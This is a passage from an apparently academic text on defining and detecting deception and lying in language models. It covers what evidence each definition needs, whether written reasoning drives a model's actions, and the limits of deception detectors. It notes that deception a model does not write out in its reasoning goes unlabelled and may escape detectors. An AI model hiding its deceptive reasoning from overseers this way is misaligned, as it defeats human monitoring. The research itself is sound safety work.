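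| Deception, by Skyrms's or Sobel's definition | Which messages the system sends in which states | The receiver's probabilities, and payoffs for Skyrms |
| Deception, by the causal definition | The system's and the target's responses to new evidence | A causal model that identifies the target |
| Lying, in epistemic logic | What the system says | The system's beliefs and intentions |

Obedience can therefore be checked from behaviour, as claimed in the argument that causal definitions suit machine learning, but intention can only partly be checked this way. Behaviour is evidence about intention only when combined with a causal model of the test. For language models, that causal model must include the prompt's effect on the system being tested.

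Access to a model's internals could provide evidence missing from its replies. Such access is most useful for the subjective definition of intention, which depends on the agent's own causal model, and for the belief operator in epistemic logic. Even Shkolnikov's experiments needed the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which developers of commercial systems may not reveal.

Reasoning text is easier to read than a network's activations, but the tester has to know whether it affects the model's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests this by combining the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another. In 396 such pairs, the models gave an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action matching the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action matching the prompt. The reasoning therefore strongly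 affected the action, though less so when the model already strongly preferred an action.

This does not show that the text contains all of a model's reasons. Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on written reasoning count any unwritten deception as honest, so a detector tested on those labels might recognise only deception that the model spells out. Detectors that read activations face a related difficulty, because researchers must first find cases where they know what the model believes and intends. Facts stated in the prompt can supply some of the beliefs, as in the secret-choice game, but researchers still need tests like the one with Amy to establish the intentions.
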